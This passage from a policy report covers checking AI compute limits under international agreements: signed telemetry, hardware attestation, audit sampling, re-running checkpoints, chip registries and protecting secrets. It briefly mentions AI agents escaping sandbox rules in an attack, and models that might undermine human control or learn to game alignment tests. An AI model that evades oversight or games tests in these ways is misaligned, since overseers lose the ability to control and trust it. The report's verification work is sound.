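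Each record includes the hash of the previous one, so the site can't later rewrite day 30's record without breaking the link to day 31. To compute the log fingerprint, the site hashes each hour's detailed log and then hashes the list of 24 results. If an auditor asks for the log from 14:00 to 15:00, the site hands it over with the other 23 hashes. The auditor recalculates the fingerprint and compares it with the one the site sent on day 31, without seeing the contents of any other hour.

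The plan implies 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training a day, and the recorded amount is about a fifth lower. The record for day 29, six days before the end of that week, would already have shown the same shortfall.

### Raw streams, summaries and exceptions

The site could instead stream every reading to the regulator. Nine readings a second from each chip, at an assumed four bytes per number, come to about 310 gigabytes a day. That volume is inconvenient, but an ordinary business internet connection could carry it. Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle. Second-by-second readings would show every crash, restart and pause in training, and a rival could learn a good deal from them about how the developer works. Birkholz and colleagues warn more generally that Evidence can reveal a great deal about a device's internal state.

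If a site sends one average per hour instead of a reading every second, it sends 3,600 times fewer readings. But a chip that works at full speed for half an hour and then stops has the same average as one that works at half speed throughout, so the summary should also give the highest and lowest values and the minutes spent on each type of work. An hour is short enough for a computation limit because the whole cluster performs 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP in that time, about 1.4% of the EU threshold.

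Exception reports reveal the least, because the site sends one only when its activity departs from the plan. But if none arrives, the regulator can't tell whether the site is following its plan or the reporting system has stopped working. Exceptions are also hard to define. If each chip failed once in 50,000 hours on average, the cluster would have 48 failures a day, and a rule that covered every failure would send the regulator too many notices. A rule that required a notice only when 1,000 or more chips changed their type of work for over an hour would be much more useful.

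The best arrangement is probably to keep the detailed log at the site, send the hourly summaries to the regulator with the weekly report, take the totals from the daily record, and send exception notices within hours. The authority would normally receive only the weekly and daily reports, which limits what it can leak.

Records will sometimes go missing for innocent reasons. A skipped record number shows that a day is missing. Running totals recover much of the missing information, because Wednesday's total includes Tuesday's work even if Tuesday's record never arrives. For any remaining gap, the authority can assume the missing chips were training at the normal rate. The 1,000 chip-hours missing on day 31 would then represent 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is negligible.

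Small gaps can add up to enough missing time to hide a large run. An undeclared run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 6.9 million chip-hours, or 3.2% of the 216 million in the 90-day plan. If the authority routinely excused gaps of up to 4% of planned chip-hours, they could hide a run above the EU threshold. A limit of 0.3% would keep the missing computation below 10²⁴ FLOP, and the gap on day 31 was only 0.04%. A site that exceeded the limit would have to explain the gap and provide the relevant logs, whether the cause was a fault or concealment.

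### What present chips can attest

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale: deployable now, near-term, in need of research and development, and speculative. The mechanisms that a treaty needs most tend to be rated least ready. Power monitoring for a whole building is deployable now. Attestation built on existing commercial chips is near-term, meaning it needs engineering but no basic research. Attestation that could withstand a government that possesses the chips still needs research, as does reliable on-chip metering of computation.

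NVIDIA's H100 already has several of the necessary parts: keys fused into the chip at manufacture, a start-up process that accepts only signed firmware, and the ability to produce signed attestation reports. Its activity counters are a separate system designed for debugging, and the reports don't cover them. Ansari considers these counters the weakest basis for metering against a dishonest operator, because firmware interfaces expose them.

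Present chips can therefore support the identity and firmware entries in the sample record reasonably well. They can also supply readings for running time and type of work, but cannot guarantee that those readings are genuine. Claims about a whole cluster are even harder to support. Ansari reports that the protected computing mode on NVIDIA chips did not cover work spread across several chips, though the source dates from April 2025 and this limit may not apply to newer chips.

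Much of the information about these features comes from the companies that sell them, and independent researchers have repeatedly found flaws in comparable products. Ansari lists several attacks, including Foreshadow and Plundervolt, on Intel's SGX, a protected area inside ordinary processors. He also quotes a report from RAND, an American research institute, which found that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Those features are meant to protect customers who share a cloud, but a telemetry duty has to deal with an operator that owns the building and can open the server.

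One way to improve the counters is to build many small meters into the chip. A design by James Petrie, which Ansari describes, would add 10,000 security blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each, together at most 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Each block would hold an allowance that falls as the chip works. Ansari doubts that so few transistors are enough to also protect the blocks themselves from attack.

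According to an estimate he cites, leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and four more years to deploy them widely enough. If work began in late 2026, the mechanisms would be in widespread use between 2032 and 2034. Until then, the authority would depend on existing counters, backed by independent meters and inspections.

### A separate processor to guard the chip

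*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting the AI chip and a second, "guarantee" processor in a tamper-proof enclosure. All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, so it could measure the chip's work without relying on the operator's software, and sign the result. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the signing key, and could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses.

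The guarantee processors could authenticate one another and combine their measurements. In the hypothetical run, each of 100,000 processors would record about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP over 90 days. Together they could sign a claim that the run used less than 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, without disclosing the exact total or how the developer divided the work. Petrie and colleagues think the same hardware could also support claims about a chip's location, the training techniques used and the results of a safety test.

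No such product exists. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is technically feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security and on the complexity of the claims they can check. Ansari adds that it is unclear from the published work how much the chip would slow down if all its traffic passed through another processor. The slowdown could be serious in training, where chips exchange data constantly.

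This design would be easier to trust than a chip maker's private system. The guarantee processor would be open source, so American and Chinese engineers could both examine it. They would still need to know that the factory had built the published design, and Petrie and colleagues accept that all parties would have to monitor the supply chain.

The proposal also allows the guarantee processor to enforce rules. For example, it could stop a chip whose owner failed to install a firmware update every three months. A reporting duty doesn't need this power. Governments that might accept a sealed meter in their data centres would be much less willing to accept a device that can shut down their chips, so the authority would be wise to ask only for the meter.

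### TRACE and the record of procedure

The guarantee processor is still a design, but a draft format for signed records of procedure is available. TRACE (2026), short for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence, is an open specification for recording how an AI agent ran. An agent is an AI system that can take actions such as calling other software. OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, developed the specification with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. The Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source projects, announced in August that it would take over governance of the specification.

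The sample record in the specification identifies the model and gives hashes of its weights, the software environment and the policy in force. It also includes an "enforcement mode", the sensitivity of the data, the number of tool calls, a verifier's verdict and a link to a public register where users can add entries but not remove them. Anyone with the record can check its signature without contacting the issuer.

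These fields match the model and containment rows of the claims table, and a similar entry could show that a developer ran a required test. The sample contains no chip-hours, FLOP or location, so the authority would have to add these fields, which matter most for a computation limit. The sample also runs on AMD's SEV-SNP, whose attestation mainly covers the server's central processor, according to Ansari. Most of the arithmetic in a frontier system happens on AI chips. TRACE lists the H100 as supported, and its next version is planned to include a more general format for AI chips.

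OPAQUE has used the July attack on Hugging Face to argue for such records. The company said that documented policies and sandbox settings do not prove which controls remained in force (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). That is correct, although OPAQUE has a product to sell. A signed record would show whether the developer had switched off the isolation rules. But if agents escaped through a gap in those rules, the rules could have stayed on throughout and the record would look normal.

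Mboizi (2026), in *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents*, notes that a record doesn't prove that a model's decisions are correct, safe or lawful. He reports that the project's documentation also excludes protection against side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signals such as power use or timing, and doesn't promise a record of the model's internal reasoning.

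It is too early to know how well the format works in practice. The June version was a preview for developers, who were warned that it might change. The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but downloads don't show that anyone is using the software, and the supporting statements come from companies involved in the project. It is also unsettled which organization will host the technical work. The original announcement named the Coalition for Secure AI, but Infosecurity Magazine later learned that the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE had removed every mention of that group.

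### Whether there is enough to verify

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra objects that good hardware won't help if developers make no claims that it can check. Cotra works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, but writes that the views are her own. She thinks outside evaluators are valuable for checking commitments, but worries that the current discussion is "putting the cart before the horse".

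Cotra argues that companies' claims about loss of control, the risk that AI systems escape human direction, are too general and imprecise to confirm or refute. No company's public claims cover all the important questions. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control, and good scores on alignment tests may show only that the model learned in training to do well on them. Cotra concludes that the first need is to produce far more evidence, through investigations that work like science, and to publish as much of it as possible.

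This is a strong objection to an authority that promises to verify safety. A signed record can't make a vague claim precise, and no entry in the sample record would show whether the model might resist its operators. The objection is much weaker against claims about computation. The claim "These chips performed no more than 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP between these dates" is either true or false, and the authority can test it without a theory of how AI systems lose control.

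Claims about procedure fall in between. Suppose the developer says it ran a named test on the day-60 copy of the model, before training continued, and got a certain score. Hashes and timestamps could confirm all of that, but not whether the test was any good. The authority would therefore need the evidence that Cotra wants before deciding which tests to require.

The wording of a commitment can make it much easier to check. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety. If a company promised to stop reinforcement learning for two weeks, telemetry would be a poor check because its practice stage looks so much like inference. If the company instead promised to leave 50,000 named chips idle for those two weeks, a regulator could check their counters and power use every day. The company could still train on other chips, so a useful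 commitment would also cap the work on those.

Narrow claims can still mislead, because ministers and journalists may read "verified" as "safe", and a developer has a strong incentive not to correct them. The authority should publish verdicts in the same limited terms as the claims, such as "computation within the declared limit". It should also publish its methods and error rates, since the records are confidential and outside scientists couldn't otherwise judge its work. That would meet part of Cotra's demand for transparency.

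Telemetry research needs more published evidence too, especially from large clusters. Publicly funded computing centres could release their chips' readings, labelled with the type of job that produced them. Switzerland's Alps supercomputer, which has more than 10,000 NVIDIA chips, was used to train Apertus, a model with public weights and training data, so its operators have fewer secrets to protect than a company would. The release would give researchers shared examples for comparing classifiers and agreeing on units and formats. The centres would also have to run some disguised jobs, because their normal work would not include attempts to hide what a job was.

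## Checking that reports are true and complete

A valid signature on the day-31 record from the hypothetical cluster shows which machines produced it and that nobody has altered it since. The record can still mislead the authority in three ways. The site may report false totals, such as 80,000 busy chips when 100,000 were running. It may report the right totals but mislabel the work, so that training appears as inference. Or the developer may have another site that sends no records.

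Baker and colleagues divide the problem similarly, and add the task of testing whether honestly declared work breaks the rules. They also note that a verification system is only about as strong as its weakest part, since a violator will choose the violation that is hardest to detect. If the authority has a 90% chance of noticing false totals, a 60% chance of noticing mislabelled work and a 10% chance of finding an undeclared site, its chance of catching a determined violator is close to 10%.

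Undeclared sites are likely to be that weakest part. War on the Rocks, an American defence-policy outlet, uses as its test case a US-Chinese agreement that would ban any training run above a set amount of computation unless the party had declared it in advance and opened it to monitoring. An undeclared run, the most serious breach, would produce no report to check. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists an "asymmetric burden of proof for verifying negative claims" as one difficulty. Inspectors could disprove a country's claim to have no secret clusters by finding one, but could not prove the claim through any number of clean inspections.

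### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each layer is a set of similar methods that, if fully developed, could deal with false totals, mislabelled work and undeclared sites on its own.

| Layer | What it observes | What the authority must trust | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Code, data and results inside the chip | The chip's designer and factory, and its resistance to tampering | Basic versions are common, but probably too weak |
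| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | The taps, and that they see enough of the traffic | Hardware and analysis both need development |
| Analog sensors | Power, temperature and other physical signals | The sensors and their seals, and a separate cluster for checking work | Could fit existing chips; methods incomplete |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know and choose to report | That somebody who knows will speak | Usable with little preparation |
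| Interviews | Employees' answers, and contradictions between them | That accomplices cannot all lie convincingly | Usable with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Informants, communications and computer systems | The government that supplies the findings | Already in use for other treaties |

Chip features offer the clearest view, because a chip could sign a statement that a particular model came from particular code and data. They also require the most trust. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities that became known in 2024 in its own and AMD's products of this kind. Software updates can fix some flaws but not those in the silicon. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

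Separate devices avoid some of this, since engineers can design them for security alone and attach them to chips already in use. But a tap between server racks captures only part of the traffic. Capturing all traffic between chips would require manufacturers to redesign proprietary network parts, some of which share a package with the chip. The tap also needs either unencrypted traffic or the decryption key. Sensors are simpler, but precise measurements might require one per chip, or millions in total. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

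The layers that rely on people are stronger because AI projects are large. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 lists 529 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini lists 1,254. These layers would be weaker if a government confined a secret project to a few loyal people or if automation reduced the number of engineers.

Using several layers helps if they fail for different reasons. If three layers each missed 40% of violations, and their failures were independent, all three together would miss only 6.4%. Real failures may not be independent, because one operator controls access to the chips, taps and meters in its building. That is a good reason to include at least one layer that relies on people.

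*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, Safe AI Forum, November 2026) discusses three complementary approaches to verification: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. On a natural reading of those labels, oversight covers whistleblower programmes, interviews, audits and inspections; proof covers certificates signed by chips and the re-running of declared work; and infrastructure covers taps, meters and chip registries. National intelligence fits none of these well, because one state gathers it without the other's cooperation. Shih and colleagues note that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that arrangements acceptable to both countries will need more research, testing and discussion with public authorities and industry.

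### Comparing chip-hours with electricity

An electricity meter provides the simplest check on the totals. If each busy chip uses 1.25 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers, network and cooling, the 2,399,000 chip-hours in the day-31 record should require about 3,000 megawatt-hours. The independent meter recorded 3,000, so the figures agree.

Suppose the site had instead left out the 20,000 stray chips and reported 1,920,000 chip-hours. That would account for 2,400 megawatt-hours. The remaining 600 megawatt-hours would run 20,000 chips for a day, so the authority could detect the omission and estimate its size.

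The answer depends heavily on the assumed 1.25 kilowatts per chip. *How to Catch a GPU* treats 10 megawatts as about 10,000 H100-class chips, or one kilowatt each. At that rate, the honest record would account for only 2,399 megawatt-hours, and the authority would start looking for 25,000 chips that don't exist. The authority would need to measure the power used per chip at each site, perhaps by running known jobs before the site opened.

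If the measured ratio is uncertain by 5%, the authority can't distinguish the work of 5,000 chips from ordinary variation. Those chips could perform 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, which is above the EU threshold. Baker and colleagues explain that a chip's power use varies with the type of arithmetic, the amount of data it moves, its clock speed and its cooling. While training Llama 3, Meta noticed that throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day.

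A finer check, which Baker and colleagues call compute accounting, starts from the declared work. The authority calculates how many chip-hours that work should have taken and compares the answer with the chip-hours it measured:

chip-hours accounted for = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilisation)

On day 31 the site declared about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. At 40% utilisation, each chip performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so this training would take about 1.9 million chip-hours. That matches the 1,920,000 chip-hours the site labelled as training.

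But the authority has to choose the utilisation figure. If it assumed 50%, because some developers achieve that, the same declaration would account for only four-fifths of the hours, and an honest but inefficient developer would appear to be hiding 16,000 chips. If it assumed too low a figure, an efficient developer could do undeclared work without leaving any hours unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the best rate achievable in practice and giving slower developers technical help to reach it. They also describe estimating operations directly from power readings, and comparing the detailed pattern of power use with the pattern expected from the declared job, but none of these methods is complete yet.

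Inspectors can learn little about mislabelled work from total electricity use, because chips use a lot of power in both training and inference. Baker and colleagues consider classifiers that distinguish the two a useful supplement, but too coarse to verify most rules alone. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, instead suggest physically limiting communication between chips. Chips in a large training run must constantly exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a chip that answers text requests sends out very little. A developer could therefore divide its inference chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The 20,000 stray chips would form about 156 such groups, which could still serve customers but would be very inefficient at training a large model together. Inspectors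 would need to monitor the wiring but not see any code.

### What random checks can find

The authority can't examine every record in detail, so it would check a sample. Over 90 days, the hypothetical site produces 2,160 hourly logs. If 5% of them are false, a log chosen at random has a 95% chance of being honest. The chance that 60 independent choices all turn up honest logs is 0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times, or about 4.6%. The chance of finding at least one false log is therefore:

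1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

This result depends on the share of logs that are false and hardly at all on how many logs there are. Sixty checks would work about as well on two million logs, which makes sampling attractive for a small authority.

A developer can make detection less likely by falsifying fewer logs. If only 1% are false, 60 checks have a 45% chance of finding one, and the authority needs about 300 to get back to 95%. The formula also requires auditors to recognise every false log they open. If they miss half of them, 60 checks have a 78% chance of catching one even when 5% of the logs are false.

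The choices must also be unpredictable. If a developer can guess which logs the auditors will open, it can make sure those are accurate, and a larger sample won't help. The authority should draw its sample only after the site has sent the hashes of its logs, so that the site cannot correct a log once it learns that an auditor wants it. The 60 logs should come from across the whole run, because 60 consecutive hours would cover less than three days.

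The calculation does not cover undeclared sites. Their logs are not among the 2,160, so the authority cannot draw one, however many logs it opens.

### Re-running part of the work

A log can match the meter reading but list the wrong job, so an auditor can repeat some of the work to test what the chips actually computed. During training, developers regularly save copies of the model, called checkpoints. The auditor picks two neighbouring checkpoints at random, trains from the earlier one with the declared code and data, and compares the result with the later one. For inference, the auditor repeats a random sample of requests. The authority could check the 20,000 stray chips this way, by putting some of the same test questions to the day-28 copy and comparing the answers.

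A match shows that the declared work leads to the declared result, but doesn't prove that the developer did that work, since some invented records might also pass. Baker and colleagues therefore add conditions that make a false record harder to construct. For example, the developer might have to start from random numbers it could not choose and use its training data in a random order. The auditor could also check that each checkpoint has memorised the data most recently used to train it, as a real one should. Researchers have tested such conditions only in limited experiments. A random data order also doesn't suit reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own data during training.

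Suppose the developer saves a checkpoint every hour and the auditor repeats 60 of the 2,160 intervals. This would take 6 million chip-hours and, at the assumed $2 per chip-hour, cost $12 million, or about 3% of the cost of the original run. A separate cluster of 10,000 chips would need 25 days. If the developer instead saved a checkpoint every minute and the auditor repeated 60 one-minute intervals, the audit would cost $200,000, but the developer would have to store 129,600 checkpoints. At an assumed 16 bytes for each of a trillion parameters, these checkpoints would take up about two million terabytes, compared with 35,000 for hourly checkpoints.

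The separate cluster is probably a bigger obstacle than the money. The developer's government must trust it to keep secrets, and the other government must trust it to run the checks faithfully, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Repeating a computation honestly can also give slightly different results, because chips round their results and the order in which they add numbers affects the rounding. With three significant figures, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 if the chip adds from left to right, because it rounds 1,004 down each time. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Chips working in parallel don't always add numbers in the same order. In some models, the answer to one request can also depend on which other requests the chip handles at the same time.

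Baker and colleagues identify six obstacles to repeating inference exactly and think fairly simple measures can remove each one. A developer could record its random choices, and the auditor could repeat whole batches of requests. Using whole-number arithmetic would remove most of the rounding problem. Training is harder to repeat exactly on many common chips, though Google DeepMind reported using fully deterministic infrastructure for its first Gemini models. Where exact repetition isn't possible, the auditor would have to accept an approximate match, with a tolerance wide enough to allow for rounding but too narrow to hide fraud. In some training experiments, the random differences were small compared with the signs of a false record. It is still uncertain whether that would hold for a run on 100,000 chips by a developer trying to deceive the auditor.

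### Finding a site that never reported

All these checks require the authority to know where a site is. To find unknown sites, it can start with the chip supply chain. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that AI chips need. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. A registry that starts at the factory could therefore track each new AI chip to a declared data centre and, eventually, to its destruction.

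Suppose factories ship a million chips in a year. The registry lists 930,000 in declared sites, 30,000 in transit and 10,000 destroyed, which leaves 30,000 unexplained. If those 30,000 were as fast as the chips in the hypothetical cluster, they could together pass 10²⁶ FLOP in 96 days. A registry entry is only a declaration, so inspectors would also have to visit a random sample of the listed chips.

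*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes checks that could support such a registry. They cover whether exported chips stay in authorised places, whether the buyers and users are legitimate, and whether anyone uses the chips for a prohibited purpose. The American export-control agency, the exporters or accredited auditors could carry out these checks. The methods are meant for American export controls, but Avellar and Grunewald think they could also help monitor an international agreement.

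Chips sold before the registry began are harder to trace. Using public sources, Epoch AI has located facilities that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.12 million more to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI looked only for large facilities, and governments could demand records that it cannot. Even so, enough chips have an uncertain location or owner to build many clusters.

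The authority can also use satellites to look for data centres, which can be distinguished by their cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* considers satellites reliable for this above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-class chips. A site of that size would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days but would need 289 days to reach 10²⁶, so satellites are much more useful for enforcing the higher threshold. The paper concludes that finding undeclared capacity is the first part of enforcement to become unworkable as the threshold falls.

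Electricity records can add to the evidence, since large data centres often have their own substations. But so many other businesses use electricity that accounting for all of it would be far more intrusive than accounting for AI chips. Scher and Thiergart propose monitoring both chips and buildings but relying mainly on the chips, partly because a developer can spread training across several sites.

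Inspections could begin without new technology. Inspectors would count the chips at declared sites and install cameras to show whether any are removed. Baker and colleagues also propose adopting the IAEA's practice of comparing a facility with its plans during construction to rule out hidden rooms. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts ten ways of detecting unauthorised training or data centres by the access they require. Some need little or no access, some need the suspected country's approval, and some depend on rules about advanced hardware. If a state refuses an inspection, the authority can still use outside observation and the existing records in its chip registry.

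The authority may also learn of an undeclared site from an employee, since a large site needs builders, equipment suppliers and maintenance staff as well as AI engineers. Baker and colleagues propose that relevant employees regularly visit an office that the verifier secures. Every visit would last the same time, so an employer could not tell from its length who had reported something. Employees could check the declarations about their own work, which might reveal an inconsistency even if they had never heard of the secret project. The authority could encourage reports with rewards, paid only for claims it had independently confirmed. The US Securities and Exchange Commission reported awarding $600 million to whistleblowers in 2023.

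### How much assurance an audit gives

A government deciding whether to rely on an audit needs to know how thorough it was. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of a company's safety and security:

- AAL-1 is an audit of one AI system, lasting from a few weeks to a few months. The auditors test the system from outside and rely on the company for much of the other information.
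- AAL-2 takes at least several months. The auditors see internal safety documents and records of how the company allocates its computing, and interview staff in several departments.
- AAL-3 lasts for years. The auditors can examine the inner workings of every model and investigate any area of concern.
- AAL-4 is continuous and assumes that the company may be actively trying to deceive the auditors. It should give what Brundage and colleagues call "treaty-grade" confirmation of the company's risks.

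AAL-1 and AAL-2 may uncover mistakes but are less likely to uncover fraud. Both could also suffer from what Brundage and colleagues call portfolio blindness, in which auditors examine a well-behaved public model and miss a riskier internal one. As with an undeclared site, the finding would be correct but incomplete.

To meet AAL-4, the hypothetical developer would have to account for its computing at every site, including unannounced work. The auditors would need to understand all its AI systems and hardware, and who makes decisions about them. They would also have to rule out any deception large enough to matter. This is even harder under a treaty, because the chip maker, the cloud company and the government might all be helping the developer deceive them. Telemetry could supply much of the computing record that AAL-4 needs, but it would not show how the company makes decisions.

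### How long the system would take to build

The published estimates cover different parts of the system and come from different years:

| Method | Estimated readiness | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors counting chips and installing cameras | Possible immediately | Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 |
| One version of a guarantee processor that fits existing chips | Less than two years to design and test | Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 |
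| Most other methods in the same survey | Years of research | Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Little preparation | Baker and colleagues, 2025 |
| Chip features, taps and sensors | No date; unreliable without substantial progress | Baker and colleagues, 2025 |
| AAL-1 | Achievable already | Brundage and colleagues, January 2026 |
| AAL-2 | Early to mid-2026, with investment | Brundage and colleagues, January 2026 |
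| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Not yet feasible | Brundage and colleagues, January 2026 |
| Location, user and use checks on exported chips | About one year | Avellar and Grunewald, September 2026 |

The development times for new technology depend on funding. Scher and Thiergart made their estimate for a guarantee processor two years ago, and no such product exists. Baker and colleagues report that grants for this type of hardware totalled $4.1 million in 2024, about a third of the cost of the 60 hourly repetitions in the example above. They recommend running pilot programmes first, then having the best available security experts attack the hardware, and only then mass-producing it.

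Engineers also need to know which claims their tools should check. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by a group that builds such tools, asks companies and governments to say which claims matter most, because some tools can serve several rules and others only one. For a telemetry authority, total chip-hours at declared sites would be a sensible first choice, since it can start checking that figure with inspectors and power meters before the more difficult technology is ready.

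## Protecting commercial and state secrets

The meters, taps and audits that make a report harder to falsify also collect information unrelated to a limit on computing. Governments have resisted inspections to protect such information. *Verification for International AI Governance* gives the example of Saddam Hussein, who kept obstructing UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would learn how his security services worked and that foreign powers would use this to attack his regime. Concern for trade secrets is also one of the main reasons the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, since inspectors would have had to examine the civilian biotechnology industry. An authority that wants telemetry from rival states will have to convince them that it will learn very little beyond whether they are complying with the limit.

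### What the records would reveal

| What a reader could learn | From which records | Who would want it |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the model | Bursts of data when the chips save a copy | Rival developers; governments that track each other's progress |
| Training methods | Second-by-second activity, crashes and restarts | Rival developers |
| Product schedule | Planned end date; the day chips switch from training to inference | Competitors and investors |
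| Customers | A cloud company's list of who rents which chips | Other cloud companies; intelligence services |
| Military work | Location of chips; jumps in use during a crisis | Rival armed forces |
| Weak points in the data centre | Firmware versions, silent chips, building layout, security systems | Hackers and saboteurs |

Several of these facts reveal more in combination. In the hypothetical 90-day run, saving a checkpoint moves about 16 terabytes off the chips, at 16 bytes for each of a trillion parameters. Anyone who saw outgoing traffic jump by that amount every hour could estimate two figures the developer had not disclosed. Dividing the traffic by 16 bytes would give the number of parameters. Applying the formula for training computation to that number and the declared total of 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP would then give about 52 trillion tokens of training text.

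A central store of such records would be worth more to a spy than any one developer's files, because it would show who was ahead, by how much, and when each competitor expected to finish. One break-in or one disloyal official would expose every member state at once. *Verification for International AI Governance* cites a RAND study that found that few institutions, if any, could withstand a sustained attack by the most capable states. A new international body is unlikely to be an exception. Baker and colleagues add that verification without restraint could concentrate information and power in whoever runs it. The authority should therefore avoid receiving most of the data.

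### Summaries, local checks and sealed records

The simplest protection is to report summaries instead of raw readings. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, power readings taken 1,000 times a second can leak data from a chip even when the chip encrypts its memory, but aggregated readings don't pose the same risk. An hourly average replaces 3.6 million of those readings with one. It still shows how much computing took place and when, so a weekly report of these averages reveals part of the product schedule. The authority can't avoid learning this, because it needs the same figures to check compliance with the limit.

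The authority can also send its checking program to the data centre and let only the answer out. If each check returns a pass or a fail, 1,000 checks release at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, whereas the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up two terabytes at two bytes per parameter. A single bit can still reveal something valuable, such as whether the model has more than a trillion parameters, so the treaty should list the questions the authority may ask.

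With local checking, the developer may suspect that the program contains a hidden way to copy data out, and the authority may suspect that the developer fed the program false readings. Both sides can examine the program before it runs, and the program can compare the readings with hashes that the site sent earlier. Some test content has to stay secret from the developer, who could otherwise train the model to pass.

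Cryptographers call those earlier hashes, such as the log fingerprint in the day-31 record, commitments. The site opens the underlying record only if a dispute arises. But a short entry is easy to guess from its hash. If the entry gives the number of chips on a military job, it must lie between 0 and 100,000, and a laptop could hash every possibility in about a second. The site should therefore attach a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and keep the random number secret until the authority has grounds to open the entry. The developer must also keep the originals, since nobody can reconstruct a lost log from its hash.

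### Confidential computing and a neutral data centre

A log may not be enough to settle what the 20,000 stray chips were doing, so the auditor may have to test the models. Confidential computing, a feature of some chips, could allow this without the developer handing the models over. It hides a program's code and data while the program runs, even from the machine's owner, and signs a statement of which program ran. The developer could load its model and the authority could load its test. Both could read the code they had agreed to share, but would otherwise see only the result.

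NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips offer the feature, and the company advertises that Blackwell can use it across large clusters at close to normal speed. However, the H100, a Hopper chip, is still vulnerable to physical attack by an operator that owns the building.

*Verification for International AI Governance* proposes a neutral data centre that the rival states would build, maintain and guard together. The developer's site would send cryptographic commitments while it worked. For an audit, the developer would send the encrypted data to the neutral centre. A program there would check that the data matched the commitments, test it against the rules and release only the verdict. Equipment at the boundary could use two keys, one from each side, to encrypt everything else that left the building, so neither side could read a stolen copy alone.

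Under this plan, the neutral centre would hold secrets from several countries' best models, even if only briefly, which would make it the most attractive target in the system. According to the same report, no civilian AI data centre today is thought able to resist a serious attack by a capable state. The centre should handle only a few disputed cases and random samples, and erase the data after each one.

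### Managed access for inspectors

Some checks still require an inspector on site. Protocols for inspecting nuclear weapons have restricted where inspectors could go, had them weigh objects and measure them from the outside, and allowed the host to cover sensitive parts. Managed access of this kind should be easier in a data centre. *Verification for International AI Governance* argues that a person walking past the racks sees little beyond the layout, hardware and cables, which are what the inspector is there to examine.

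*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) is more cautious. It warns that inspectors could gather details about the installed hardware, its vulnerabilities and the site's security systems. Inspectors can't read a model's weights by looking at a server, but a map of the site's entrances and a list of its outdated equipment would help a saboteur.

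Inspectors would need to reach certain rows, read serial numbers and trace cables to examine the 20,000 stray chips. The host could choose the route, cover the other rows and supply the camera, while the inspectors chose what to photograph. The host could then ask them to blur anything unrelated before the pictures left the site. Governments can make such visits much easier by keeping military equipment out of their AI data centres.

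The location of military chips may itself be secret. One idea in *Verification for International AI Governance* is to put the chips in containers with sealed monitors, inspect the containers, and let the state move them to undisclosed places. The monitors' raw data would have to stay private, since precise timestamps on a loud noise or an electromagnetic pulse could reveal where a container was. The authority also could not inspect the containers unannounced. It could ask the state to bring one to an agreed place, but the state would choose when it arrived.

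### How a proof can hide the evidence

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, suppose a developer tells a colour-blind auditor that two balls have different colours. The auditor hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same colour, the developer would have to guess, with about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, the auditor can be confident that the colours differ without knowing what either colour is.

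Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, published in June 2026, propose a way to do something similar for a training run. On the hypothetical cluster it would work as follows:

1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of its training procedure, starting weights and dataset. It also publishes the limit it promises to respect, say 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.
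2. The auditor picks examples at random from the hashed dataset. The developer runs one training step on them and proves that it followed the hashed procedure, which ties the hashes to work on real chips.
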